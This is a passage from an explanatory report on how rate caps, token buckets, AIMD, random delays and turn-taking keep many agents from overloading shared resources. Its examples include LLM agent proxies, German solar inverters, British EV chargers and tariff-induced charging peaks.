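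### Switching rarely after a loss

Even without load figures, a group can balance itself more closely than coin flips would. In the minority game, players on the less crowded side win. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel (2000), in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, had winners stay where they were and each loser switch sides with a small probability p, using a private draw.

Suppose p = 2x/N, where N is the number of players. About half of them are on the crowded side, so an average of x players switch each round. Reents and colleagues measured waste by σ², the average squared difference between the numbers on the two sides. For a large group,

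σ² = 1 + 4x + (4/3)x²

This formula does not contain N, whereas coin flips give σ² = N. If one player switches per round on average, σ² is about 6 whether there are a thousand players or a million.

When the switching probability p is larger, so many players leave the crowded side that it becomes the less crowded one, and the majority changes sides every round. This begins when p is of the order of 1/√N. The table applies Reents and colleagues' formulas to 1,001 players.

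| Rule | Players switching per round | Typical difference between the sides |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 500 | 32 |
| p = 0.002 | 1 | 2.5 |
| p = 0.02 | 10 | 13 |
| p = 0.2 | 111 | 116 |
| p = 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

In the last row, the 501 players on the crowded side all join the other 500, and from then on everyone moves together.

At p = 0.002, the variance is far below what it would be if the agents acted independently, so the correlation r is negative, about −0.001. The factor (N − 1) multiplies r, so the agents' slight tendency to offset each other removes nearly all the fluctuation. A tiny positive correlation can greatly increase the fluctuation for the same reason.

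At the smallest probabilities, the group responds slowly to change. If an outside event leaves 600 of the 1,001 players on one side, the group takes about 90 rounds to return to balance at p = 0.002, and about nine at p = 0.02. The larger value is therefore better when conditions change often, even though it causes larger normal fluctuations. Using the rule also requires knowing roughly how many players there are. With p = 0.02, a group of 1,001 does better than it would by flipping coins, but a group of 100,000 would swing from side to side.

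Players may not find a suitable probability by themselves. In a simulation from *Evolutionary Minority Games*, each player had its own switching probability, which evolved. Very small values became more common in larger groups, but the rest of the distribution hardly changed.

### How individual caps bound the total

Limits on switching do not help when demand is too high on both sides. The simplest remedy then is a fixed cap on what each agent may take. If each of N agents may take at most C/N units in a period, their total cannot exceed the capacity C. For example, a hundred programs sharing 6,000 requests a minute would get 60 each. Unlike the reserve for random choices, the cap is guaranteed to keep the total within capacity however strongly the agents are correlated.

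The cap does not make the programs act independently. Suppose each of the 100 programs has 120 requests to send every other minute and none in between. Without a cap, demand alternates between 12,000 and zero. With a cap of 60 per program, it alternates between 6,000 and zero if the programs drop the rest of their requests. They are still perfectly correlated, and half the capacity goes unused. The provider serves no more requests than before, so the cap is useful only if the excess would have done harm, for example by crashing the server. But if the programs can hold the remaining 60 requests for the next minute, all the work gets done and demand stays at 6,000.

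Equal caps also waste capacity when needs are unequal. Suppose 20 busy programs each have 200 requests to send in a given minute, and 80 quiet ones each have ten. Total demand is 4,800, well within capacity. But a cap of 60 per program limits the busy programs to 1,200 requests in total, while the quiet ones send 800. The cap blocks 2,800 requests while the provider has room for another 4,000.

An operator can raise the cap to 200 and rely on few programs being busy at once. Up to 30 programs can then send their full 200 in the same minute. If each is busy in 20% of minutes, independently of the others, more than 30 are busy in only about 0.6% of minutes. If they are all busy in the same minutes, demand reaches 20,000 in 20% of minutes. Generous caps reduce the capacity needed by assuming independence, so they fail when synchrony is strongest.

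A cap can also help agents find a good arrangement. Zahavi, Keslassy and Kolodny (2016), in *Distributed Adaptive Routing Convergence to Non-Blocking DCN Routing Assignments*, studied throttling each flow in a data centre to half the network's rate. Any link can then carry two flows without overload, so flows can more easily find routes that do not block each other. However, a flow that is alone on its link still runs at half speed.

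### Token buckets

A cap of 15 requests a minute is awkward for a program that is usually idle but sometimes needs to send ten requests quickly. A token bucket allows short bursts while limiting the long-run rate. The tokens here are permits, unrelated to the pieces of text that language models process. The bucket works as follows:

1. It gains tokens at a steady rate, such as one every four seconds.
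2. It holds at most a fixed number, such as ten, and discards any more.
3. Each request uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the agent waits for the next one.

An agent with a bucket of size b and a refill rate of g tokens a minute can send at most b + gt requests in t minutes, so a hundred agents can send at most 100b + 100gt. If b = 10 and g = 15, the hundred agents can send up to 1,000 requests at once, plus up to 1,500 a minute after that.

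A server that handles 1,500 requests a minute can sustain the agents' long-run rate but may not cope with a burst. If 100 agents with full buckets of 10 tokens act together, 1,000 requests arrive at once. The resulting queue does not shrink while the agents use every new token, because requests arrive as fast as the server completes them. Cutting each agent's refill rate from 15 to 12 tokens a minute leaves the server with spare capacity for 300 requests a minute, enough to clear the queue in a little over three minutes. Cutting the bucket size from 10 to two reduces the initial burst to 200 requests.

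Agents that empty their buckets together also receive their next tokens together, so they may send 100 requests at once every four seconds. Starting each agent's refill clock at a random time spreads these requests out, for the same reason that jitter does.

### When the resource has to grow back

A cap is easy to calculate when capacity is fixed, but the amount of some resources available depends on how much agents took earlier. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated a shared energy reserve that refills fastest when it is half full and not at all when it is empty. Groups of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 drew on it for 24 rounds. Each agent needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kWh, so it had to cover the remaining 2.75 kWh by drawing on the reserve or using less.

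In the scarcest condition, the agents together needed 11 kWh a round from a reserve that could replace at most 9.17 kWh. At the low reasoning setting, 29 of 30 groups emptied the reserve. The only restriction was rationing, which cut every request by the same proportion when the reserve could not cover them all. By then the reserve was already too low to recover without new contributions.

The experiment did not test caps, but its numbers can be used to set one. Four agents could each take about 2.29 kWh without lowering a half-full reserve, and would have to do without another 0.46 kWh. A fixed cap at that level has no safety margin, so the cap has to fall as the reserve does. If the reserve drops from 30 kWh to 25, it replaces only 8.9 kWh a round, and agents that keep taking a total of 9.17 kWh will empty it.

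Random choice at the same average rate would not have helped, because the agents' average demand was already too high. Caps can reduce such demand whether or not the agents are synchronised.

### Limits that adjust to congestion

When nobody knows the capacity or the number of agents, each agent can adjust its own limit using additive increase, multiplicative decrease (AIMD), a method that computers use to control their sending rates on the internet. While there is no congestion, an agent adds a fixed amount to its limit each round. When it detects congestion, it multiplies the limit by a fraction, often one half.

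Suppose two agents share a capacity of 100 and start with limits of 80 and 10. Each agent raises its limit by one every round and halves it when the two limits add up to more than the capacity. After six rounds, the limits are 86 and 16, so the agents halve them to 43 and 8. After another 25 rounds, the limits are 68 and 33, and the agents halve them again. Raising both limits by one does not change the difference between them, but each cut halves it, from 70 to 35 and then to 17.5. The agents therefore approach equal shares without communicating.

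If all agents see the same congestion signal, AIMD leaves them synchronised. They all halve their limits together, so the total moves between about 50% and 100% of capacity and averages about 75%. If ten agents with equal limits took turns halving them, each cut would reduce the total by only 5%, and average use would be about 97%. One way to spread out the cuts is to signal agents at random, with a probability that rises with congestion.

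Smaller increases limit how far agents can exceed capacity, but they also slow the recovery. If 100 agents each raise their rate by one request a minute, their total can exceed capacity by up to 100 requests a minute before they respond, and by more if the signal is late. With 1,000 agents, the possible excess is ten times as large. But after a provider doubles its capacity from 6,000 to 12,000 requests a minute, 100 agents making the same increase each round need 60 rounds to use it all.

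### HiveMind: several limits behind one proxy

On 15 April 2026, 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were working in parallel through one account when three of them failed. Two lost their connections and one received a server error. Each had processed about 45,000 tokens, and that work was lost. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, who had started the agents, argue that starting each one five seconds after the last would have saved them all. They built HiveMind, a proxy through which all the agents send their requests to the model provider, and gave it several controls:

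- Admission control limits how many requests can be in progress at once. Other requests wait.
- Rate tracking counts recent requests and reads the provider's reports of how much of the limit remains.
- AIMD adjusts the number of simultaneous requests. It adds 0.5 when responses are fast enough and halves the number when they are slow or fail.
- A circuit breaker stops all requests for ten seconds if at least half of the last 20 failed, then lets one through as a test.
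- Token budgets give each agent a ceiling on the text it may process. HiveMind warns an agent at 85% of its ceiling, and saves its state and stops it at 100%.
- A priority queue decides which task goes first.

HiveMind also retries failed requests itself, using back-off with jitter.

Agyemang and colleagues tested the proxy on a simulated provider. In each scenario, an agent made a series of requests and failed permanently at the first error it could not recover from.

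| Scenario | Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors added | Agents failing without HiveMind | With HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5 | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium group | 10 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Large group | 20 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Very large group | 50 | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Replay of the incident | 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| Stress test | 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
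| Sudden delays | 10 | 60 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The runs took longer with HiveMind because requests had to wait, but more agents finished. Agyemang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures in the replay and the stress test to the added errors. That cannot explain why 10% of agents also failed in two groups where no errors were added.

The replay was harsher than the incident, with eight of the 11 simulated agents failing without HiveMind, compared with three of the 11 real ones. Agyemang and colleagues then repeated the replay with parts of the system switched off.

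| Version of HiveMind | Agents failing, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Without admission control | 0 |
| Without rate tracking | 0 |
| Without AIMD | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 (81.8%) |

The paper concludes that retries matter most and that admission control alone is not enough. The second conclusion is sound for agents that give up after one error. But the test reveals little about how well limits prevent crowding, because the simulator made 13% of requests fail at random regardless of how many agents were active, and no limit on simultaneous requests could prevent those failures. An agent that makes eight requests and cannot retry would avoid those errors only about a third of the time (0.87⁸ = 0.33).

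Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, since the complete system lost no agents here but lost two in the main test of the same replay. The scenarios without added errors are better evidence that controlling requests helps, although they don't show which control was responsible.

The tests also leave out an important alternative, in which each agent retries by itself after well-chosen random delays. Agyemang and colleagues reject separate retries because ten agents refused together would all try again together. That would happen with fixed delays, but random delays over a wide range would spread the retries out. Their tests with real models don't show whether HiveMind works better than this alternative either. The models ran on local servers that queue requests themselves, so all ten agents succeeded with and without HiveMind. These tests show only that the proxy added less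 than three milliseconds per request.

HiveMind is only partly a distributed limit. Each agent has its own token budget, but the other controls depend on a single proxy that handles every request. The proxy can give an idle agent's share to a busy one, which fixed individual caps cannot do. However, all the agents must use the same proxy, and Agyemang and colleagues have not yet tested a version spread over several machines at scale.

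*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a shared proxy would be hard to arrange. Many assistants use the same rate-limited service, but each works for a different user, and they have no way to agree on how much each should take. Any limit would have to be built into each assistant or set by the provider, which can cap each account separately.

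## What electricity grids, roads and markets show

Large numbers of real devices on electricity grids have run with random delays, graded responses and limits, though most of them follow fixed rules and do not learn. Synchrony can harm a grid in two ways. Generation has to match demand from second to second across the whole network, so a sudden jump in either is dangerous even if it is brief. Cars that charge in the same hour can also overload the transformer that serves a few streets, even if they start minutes apart. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

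### Solar inverters with one shared threshold

The European grid runs at 50 hertz. Its frequency rises when generators produce more than customers use, and falls when they produce less. In Germany, the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid used to follow a common rule to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. One inverter switching off helps the grid by removing a little surplus power, but if all of them switch off at once, they can turn a small surplus into a large shortage.

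In *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), FNN, the grid-technology forum of the German engineering association VDE, counted about 315,000 solar systems that needed a refit. Each had started up since September 2005 and had more than 10 kilowatts of panels. Together they could produce about 9 gigawatts (GW). The reserve in the European grid can make up for a sudden loss of at most 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page by Germany's economics ministry. The ministry could not rule out a power failure if the loss were larger.

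Suppose all 9 GW are running on a sunny day and a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 hertz. With one shared threshold, every inverter switches off and the grid is suddenly 8 GW short. If the inverters are instead divided into ten groups of 0.9 GW with slightly different thresholds, the first group switches off and leaves a surplus of 0.1 GW. If the frequency keeps rising, the second group follows and leaves a shortage of 0.8 GW, which the reserve can cover. The thresholds have to be far enough apart for the frequency to respond before the next group switches off.

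FNN's options included both kinds of remedy. One spread the switch-off frequencies at random according to the type of inverter. Another had each inverter follow a curve, reducing its output gradually as the frequency rose instead of switching off. With the curve, the inverters remain perfectly synchronised, but each gives up only a small part of its output, about 11% in the example, where they need to shed 1 GW out of 9. This is the same principle as correcting only part of an imbalance between two roads.

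The inverters also need a rule for reconnecting, because the surplus would return if they all reconnected at once. FNN's option with random thresholds had each inverter reconnect after 30 seconds, so inverters that switched off at different times would also reconnect at different times.

Changing the settings took years because technicians had to reach equipment already on people's roofs. VDE FNN expected 8,500 to 11,000 refits a month over three to four years. The government made the new settings compulsory in 2012, and about 200,000 systems had them by August 2014, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). Some 90,000 medium-sized systems missed a May deadline because grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. Grid operators had to finance the work.

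The danger was calculated from the number of inverters that shared the threshold and the size of the reserve. This makes the case a good example of finding synchrony before it does damage, but it provides no before-and-after measurement of the remedy. The ministry describes a similar problem at 49.5 hertz, which involved wind farms, biomass plants and small hydroelectric stations as well as solar panels.

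### Britain's random delay for car chargers

Britain put randomness into car chargers at the point of sale. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* apply to private charge points sold for homes and workplaces, and most of the rules took effect on 30 June 2022. As made in 2021, regulation 11 sets these requirements:

- Whenever a charger is about to start charging a car or change its charging rate, it waits for a random time of up to 600 seconds.
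- The charger makes a new draw each time, to the nearest second.
- It must be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and its operator must be able to change the maximum remotely.
- The owner can cancel the delay on any occasion.

The delay does not apply if something else has already added an equivalent one, or if the charger is providing "response" services, which means changing its demand at the request of a company that helps balance the grid. During response services, the grid needs many chargers to act quickly, so synchrony is useful.

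The same regulations also make a random delay more necessary, because they require new chargers to come with preset charging hours outside peak times, which are 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Owners can change these hours, but many chargers could be left with a start time of exactly 10 p.m.

A random delay of up to ten minutes can greatly reduce the jump in demand when many electric cars are set to start charging at the same time. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers start together, demand rises by 7 gigawatts at once. If they start at random over ten minutes, demand rises by about 12 megawatts a second, and power stations have time to increase their output. The average driver waits five minutes, which hardly matters for a car parked all night.

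The same delay does almost nothing for the local transformer. If every charge takes one hour, all the cars are still charging together from minute 10 to minute 60. Even with the longest delay that chargers must support, 30 minutes, they all overlap for half an hour. For random starts spread evenly over a window of length D, the largest share of cars charging at once is about

min(1, charging time ÷ D)

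Halving the peak of one-hour charges therefore takes a two-hour window. Longer charges need even longer windows.

### What the evaluations of the British rule found

Nobody has yet shown how much the British delay has helped the grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) covers how the rules were introduced, but not their effects on peak demand or grid stability. The consultancies Ricardo and Thinks Insight & Strategy carried out the evaluation from November 2022 to September 2023, interviewing manufacturers and charger owners.

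By early 2023, manufacturers reported that over 90% of the models on sale had the required features, apart from security features that became compulsory later. Many home users paid little attention to the settings after installation and seldom overrode them. Because the random delay is switched on by default, it keeps working when owners ignore it. The interviews cannot show how often the delay runs. Most of the businesses in the study did not yet have smart chargers, and none could say how often anyone used or overrode the delay.

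The cost of the delay alone is also unknown. Charger prices rose slightly when the regulations took effect, but the regulations covered much more than random delays, and manufacturers were also facing a chip shortage and rising prices then. Even after the rise, chargers cost less than they had in the first half of 2020 or 2021.

Checking a charger from the outside proved difficult. *Assessing compliance with the EVSCP Regulations* describes how the testing company TÜV SÜD tried out methods on two chargers for OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator. OPSS published the study in March 2026, but the tests took place before the rules came into force, when both chargers were still in development. One had no random delay. The other delayed scheduled charges but not those a user started by hand, which would have broken the rules.

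TÜV SÜD planned to record many delays and apply a runs test, which checks whether high and low values follow each other in a pattern. The engineers could not do this because the second charger did not show when a delay had begun. A runs test on one charger would also miss the most serious fault, a seed shared by every charger of one model. A tester would need to compare several chargers at the same scheduled moment to find that fault.

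Some manufacturers told TÜV SÜD that they also planned to randomise the end of a charge, because a sudden fall in demand can be as harmful as a sudden rise. Random start times spread out the end times only if each charge runs for its full length. If timers stop all the chargers when the cheap hours end, the chargers still switch off together.

### Cheap hours that become the new peak

Most of the evidence on car charging concerns the local transformer. Many electricity tariffs are cheaper at night, which gives every car the same reason to charge then. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 44 studies of how cars that respond to prices affect local grids. Six of them used field experiments or smart-meter data, and five of those six found a new peak. These are some of the results as Hirth summarises them:

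| Place | What drivers or their chargers responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta, Canada | A reward for charging at night or around midday | Total overloads more than doubled |
| Alberta, Canada | Managed charging | Overloads halved |
| Netherlands | An extra charge for drawing more than 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. | Charging moved to after 2 a.m., and the new overloads outweighed the relief |
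| Netherlands | The same charge at all hours | No effect on groups of homes |
| Utrecht, Netherlands | Hourly prices plus a charge based on the load on the local transformer | Time with congestion fell from 1.6% to 1.3% |

The Alberta trial, by Bailey and colleagues, is especially useful because it randomly assigned 202 car owners to different schemes. The researchers grouped the cars into sets of ten and used their real charging to calculate when each set would have overloaded a hypothetical transformer of 12 to 24 kW. As intended, a reward of 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) led each driver to move charging out of the evening, and this shift caused the cars to charge at the same time.

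The Dutch trial of 600 households shows a weakness of limits that apply only at certain hours. Households delayed some of their electricity use until the extra charge ended at 2 a.m., which created a new peak, and they did not lower their own peaks. A charge at all hours avoided the new peak, but neither charge reduced the load on groups of homes.

In Utrecht, the company that ran the public charging stations chose the charging times, taking into account the load on each transformer. The scheme also capped charging in the cheapest periods to prevent a delayed peak. Of the six cases, only this one, which combined local information with a cap, had no new peak. The improvement was small, but congestion had already been rare.

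Another study applied real charging data from 96 British homes to simulated neighbourhoods. The cheapest hours began at 11.30 p.m., and when about 20% or more of homes had an electric car, the new peak formed at around 1 a.m. The timing suggests that long charges were overlapping, which a ten-minute delay would not prevent.

### Random starts, staggered tariffs and limits in simulations

Hirth's review also covers simulations that tested remedies for synchronised charging. In one, by Jones and colleagues, cars on ten American power lines did not start charging until the expensive hours ended at 7 p.m. The residential peak rose by 20% when all the cars started immediately, but fell by 5% when they started at random times.

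Random starting times did not always prevent overloads. Hein and colleagues simulated a German village with electric cars and heat pumps in 30% of homes. Without the cars and heat pumps, the transformer's load was 38% of its rating. Charging at the cheapest times pushed it to 253%. Random starting times lowered this to 112%, still an overload, because they spread out the new demand without removing it.

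Utilities can also give groups of customers different cheap hours. In a South Australian simulation by Wu and colleagues, every home had an electric car and the cheap hours began for everyone at 1 a.m. This overloaded 34 of 56 transformers, compared with five under a tariff with no cheap hours. Staggered starting times avoided the overloads. The only disadvantage for customers is that some have to wait longer for the cheap period.

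A charge based on each home's highest monthly demand works like a soft limit. Lundblad and colleagues simulated Swedish grids in which all cars were electric. Average local peaks rose by 73% when cars followed the hourly price and by 51% with ordinary charging habits, but by only 10% when the tariff included this kind of charge. The Dutch trial is a reason for caution, because simulated households respond perfectly to a charge on their peak and real ones may not.

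The savings can be large if households do respond. Semmelmann and colleagues studied ten representative German grids whose customers had electric cars, heat pumps, solar panels and batteries. As more customers followed hourly prices, the cost of strengthening the grids rose from €22 million to €55 million. Network charges divided into segments kept the increase below €1 million.

### When the price responds to the crowd

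Of the 38 simulations in Hirth's review, 34 treat the electricity price as fixed in advance. In those simulations, a million cars can charge in the cheapest hour without raising its price. In a real market, the extra demand would raise the price in that hour and make other hours more attractive. Hirth simulated the effect of this price response.

The simulation follows 100 German homes on one transformer through a year. Up to 50 of them have a car that charges when electricity is cheap and may sell some of it back when it is expensive. The cars have 60 kWh batteries and 11 kW chargers. They do not learn; the simulation gives each one the charging schedule that minimises its household's bill, based on all prices for the month. Hirth measured the average load in the highest 1% of hours and corrected it for the 18% growth in annual electricity use.

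| Prices | Change in peak, corrected for growth | Peak load implied by these figures |
|---|---|---|
| No price-following cars | – | 143 kW |
| Fixed in advance | +260% | 607 kW |
| Responding to demand | +5% | 177 kW |

In the main version of the model, the price in euros per megawatt-hour is roughly

0.0018 × R³

where R is the demand in GW that wind and solar power leave for other sources to meet. An additional term covers price movements that demand does not explain. At R = 20, the formula gives about €14. Another 10 GW of charging raises it to €49. If a national fleet of 9.5 million cars all charged at once, it would add 105 GW and push the price above €3,500, so no car would want to charge in that hour.

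The cars settle into a charging pattern where no one can save money by changing hours. Charging spreads over several hours until their prices are about equal, and the cars never use more than about half of their combined charging power. Narrower price differences also make it less profitable to buy electricity and sell it later. The share of charged energy that owners sell back or use at home falls from over two-thirds to about half.

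The price then acts as a shared signal that corrects itself, like the attendance record in Arthur's bar model, but only if it changes before the cars commit to an hour. If a company posts prices in advance and the cars react afterwards, they will still crowd into the cheapest hour.

Flath and Gottwalt, whose work Hirth reviews, simulated 900 homes. With a posted price, peak demand was about 11 times as high as under a flat tariff. When the price changed after each electric car chose when to charge, the new peak disappeared. Letting cars choose in turn has the same benefit as letting one driver at a time reconsider a route.

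Hirth's model also doesn't show how cars would be divided among equally priced hours in practice. When five night hours cost the same, a car saves nothing by choosing one over another. If every car's software chose the earliest, the cars would all start together again. Hirth avoids this by calculating prices and charging in a single optimisation, and by assuming 190,000 identical local grids, so that charging spread out nationally is also spread out on each street. Real electricity retailers would have to predict their customers' demand, bid for a suitable amount in each hour and then divide the cars among the hours. Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that retailers do not yet make such predictions. Having each car privately pick at random among equally cheap hours could help prevent neighbours' cars from charging at the same time.

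The result depends on cars being spread evenly across the country. If only a quarter of local grids have many electric cars, the national price responds less, and the peak in those grids rises by 78% instead of 5%. With measured household demand from Zurich in place of artificial profiles, it rises by 41%. Lilienkamp and colleagues also let prices respond, in a model of the whole German grid, and found a smaller benefit. The national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with responsive ones, but even with responsive prices, charging reached up to 40 GW in single hours.

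In the simulation, limiting each charger to 5.5 kW, half its original power, also reduced the rise in the peak from 260% to 102% when prices did not respond. However, cars that charge more slowly can absorb less cheap power and provide less help to the grid in an emergency.

### Chargers that learn

*Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) tests chargers that do learn. Twenty simulated cars arrive around 9 am, stay for seven to ten hours and need to reach 80% charge. Electricity is cheapest when solar output is highest, so the same hours are best for every car. If too many try to charge at once, the system disconnects the excess cars at random, and they have to try again.

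Rate and colleagues compared three main approaches. "Greedy" cars always choose the cheapest remaining times. Cars using linear Thompson sampling estimate how rewarding each time slot is. Each car then draws its own random value for each slot, with a wider spread when the estimate is less certain, and chooses the slots with the highest values. The third group uses policy-gradient methods, which gradually adjust a neural network to favour actions that have earned higher rewards.

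Greedy cars did best when there was enough power for all of them and their price information was accurate. When capacity was low, they earned their lowest rewards and most often left without enough charge. The cause was often timing rather than a lack of power. The average car needs about 37 kWh, or 1.7 hours at 22 kW, so 20 cars need about 33 hours of charging in total. If six cars can charge at once, an eight-hour day provides about 48 hours of charging. The greedy cars wasted much of that time by competing to charge at midday.

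Both kinds of learner avoided some of this crowding because a failed attempt earned nothing. The policy-gradient learners left fewer cars short of charge when between 20% and 50% of the cars could charge together. One of these methods, PPO, limits how far each update can change the odds of an action. This step-size limit probably does not explain the result, since A2C, which has no such limit, also did well.

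With room for 30% of the cars, the policy-gradient learners needed about 500 simulated days to overtake Thompson sampling, which found a reasonable solution much faster. No driver would accept a year and a half of poor charging, so a company would have to train the policy-gradient learners in simulation first.

When ten cars using PPO shared scarce capacity with ten using Thompson sampling, the Thompson sampling cars did well at first, then got worse as the PPO cars learned to work around their habits. Thompson sampling assumes that the average reward of a time slot stays the same, which stops being true when other cars keep adapting. A learning rule that works well among its own copies may therefore need retesting when a competitor's product joins the same grid.

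In these simulations, agents that simply followed the price crowded together more than learners that were affected by congestion, so the results do not show that learning itself creates new peaks. A learner that sees only the price and is never penalised for an overload would not have the same reason to spread out. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) warns that methods that overlook interactions among many agents may just move peak demand to another time.

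Another approach is to have one coordinator do the learning. In *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent offers households payments to use less power when total demand approaches a limit. On one simulated test day, it cut the combined peak of three households by 36%, from 11.89 kW to 7.60 kW, with no significant new peak afterwards. The agent had access to total demand and could pay each household a different amount, which separate chargers cannot do. Three households are also too few to show whether thousands would respond to the payments in the same way at the same time.

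### Roads and trading venues

The question of whether everyone should receive the same advice applies to roads as well as electricity prices. Suppose 1,000 drivers can use a main road, which takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it, or a bypass that always takes 35 minutes. If an app sends everyone down the main road, the trip takes 40 minutes. If it recommends the bypass to 250 drivers chosen at random and they all follow the advice, both routes take 35 minutes. If only half of those 250 follow it, the main road takes 37.5 minutes.

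The app could lower the average further by sending 625 drivers to the bypass. The main road would then take 27.5 minutes and the average trip about 32, but most drivers would travel 7.5 minutes longer than the rest. A field test of varied route advice therefore needs to record the average time saved, how many drivers follow the advice, and how much longer their trips take.

Trading venues can also use delays, random times and limits, but often for purposes other than reducing synchrony. Holding every order for the same fraction of a second reduces the advantage of the fastest traders, but orders sent together still arrive together. Closing an auction at a random moment makes last-moment price manipulation harder, but the closing time is the same for everyone, so programs with the same strategy can still place the same orders. Separate random delays would spread those orders out but make each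 trader less certain of the price.

Position limits restrict how much of an asset one trader may hold, which makes it harder for a single trader to dominate a market. Like other individual caps, they also limit the total that similar programs can sell, but the programs may still all sell in the same second.

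## Whether agents will comply and who bears the cost

A rule that helps a group may not suit each of its members. For example, suppose the 100 agents that share a provider's limit of 15 requests a minute each wait a random time of up to ten minutes before sending a request. An agent that skips the delay saves five minutes on average. If they all skip it, 100 requests arrive at once and the provider refuses 85.

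As long as no more than 15 agents skip the random delay, the provider refuses only agents that follow the rule, because the skippers arrive first and take places in the first minute. Five skippers leave ten of that minute's 15 places for the nine or ten other agents that typically draw a time in it, which raises the chance that the provider has to refuse someone from 4% to 35%. Fifteen skippers take every place, so the provider refuses every other agent that arrives in that minute.

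Agents have an incentive to skip the random delay however many others do, because an agent that skips it and is refused can still draw a delay and follow the rule from then on. Penalising refused requests would not fully solve this. No skipper would be penalised if there were 15 or fewer of them, and the penalty would also fall on agents that followed the rule but drew an early time.

The temptation not to comply is weaker when waiting does little harm, as with a car charging overnight. In the final round with two servers, self-interested choices would leave the group worse off by only about 0.1 of a job. By contrast, people who shared the two roads with 15 language-model agents had journeys 37 minutes shorter than the agents' journeys, which gave them a strong reason not to copy the agents.

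### What an outsider can check

Caps are the easiest remedy to enforce. If each account may send 60 requests a minute, the provider can count them and refuse the 61st without knowing how the agent decides. The main loophole is that one owner can open several accounts.

A random delay is harder to check, because a single short wait could be chance. An honest agent with a ten-minute window acts within the first 30 seconds 5% of the time, but does so three times in a row only once in 8,000 tries. A checker can therefore soon identify an agent that always skips the delay, but only if the checker knows when each agent was ready to act. TÜV SÜD's engineers could not determine this for one of the two car chargers they tested.

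Partial cheating takes longer to detect. Suppose a charger picks its delay at random from zero to five minutes instead of zero to ten. After ten nights, all its delays have been under five minutes, which happens to an honest charger with probability 1 in 1,024. But among a million honest chargers, about 1,000 would show the same pattern by chance. An inspector who wanted to wrongly accuse only about one of them would have to watch for 20 nights.

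Choice probabilities take the most data to verify. Suppose visitors to the El Farol bar should go with probability 0.55, and one goes with probability 0.65. A test that wrongly flags 5% of compliant visitors and detects 80% of those who deviate this much needs about 150 evenings, or nearly three years at one evening a week. A visitor who goes on 55% of evenings but picks the ones likely to be quiet would still pass.

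| Remedy | What the checker has to record | Evidence of a breach | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Each agent's total | One request too many | The provider or network operator |
| Random delay | When each agent was ready and when it acted | Several short waits in a row | A regulator that tests devices before sale |
| Choice probability | Every decision, including decisions not to act | A hundred rounds or more | Whoever controls the agents' software |

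An operator can avoid much of this checking by making the random draw itself. For example, a provider that can hold requests at its gateway could delay each one by a random time, so that agents could not skip the delay.

### Taking turns by a common signal

Agents that meet repeatedly can also take turns. Ten stations sharing one radio channel could each transmit in the minutes that end in a particular digit, if they could agree on who gets which digit. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014) describes how identical agents can settle this without exchanging messages. The agents need a common signal that keeps returning to each of K values, such as a clock or a digit of a share price. A clock digit doesn't favour any channel, so each agent can learn its own response to it, whereas a traffic tip makes drivers act alike because it points them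 all to the same road.

Each agent keeps a table with one entry for every value of the signal. The entry is either a channel or an instruction to stay silent. The agent learns as follows:

1. At the start, it fills every entry with a channel chosen at random.
2. When a value comes up, it transmits on the channel listed for that value. If no other agent uses the channel, it keeps the entry.
3. If there is a collision, it makes a private draw and changes the entry to silence with probability p.
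4. If the entry is silence, it listens to a random channel. If that channel is free, it enters the channel in its table.

Once an agent has a channel to itself for some value of the common signal, the silent agents detect that the channel is busy and do not transmit on it for that value. The agents' private draws therefore determine who gets each turn, and every agent can tell from the common signal whose turn it is.

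Cigler and Faltings prove that the expected learning time is finite. For one channel and one signal value, it grows at most in proportion to

log N ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where N is the number of agents. The logarithm appears because each collision removes about a share p of the remaining rivals. If p is very small, agents take a long time to give way. If it is close to 1, they may all give way at once and have to start again. With more signal values, the limit grows slightly faster than K, though in simulations with 64 agents the time grew roughly in proportion to K. After learning, every channel carries exactly one agent in every round, far above the 37% ceiling of random access.

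The turns may be unequal, because the agents settle each signal value separately. With C channels, an agent wins a channel for any one value with probability C/N. Over K values, its number of turns varies like the number of heads in K tosses of a biased coin. Cigler and Faltings measure equality with the Jain index, which is 1 if all agents get the same number of turns and 1/N if one agent gets them all. It equals the squared mean divided by the mean of the squares, which here gives

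Jain index = CK ÷ (CK + N − C)

The table applies this to ten agents and one channel.

| Signal values | Jain index | Agents that never get a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.003% |

More signal values make the shares fairer because good and bad luck average out over more draws. The price is a longer learning period.

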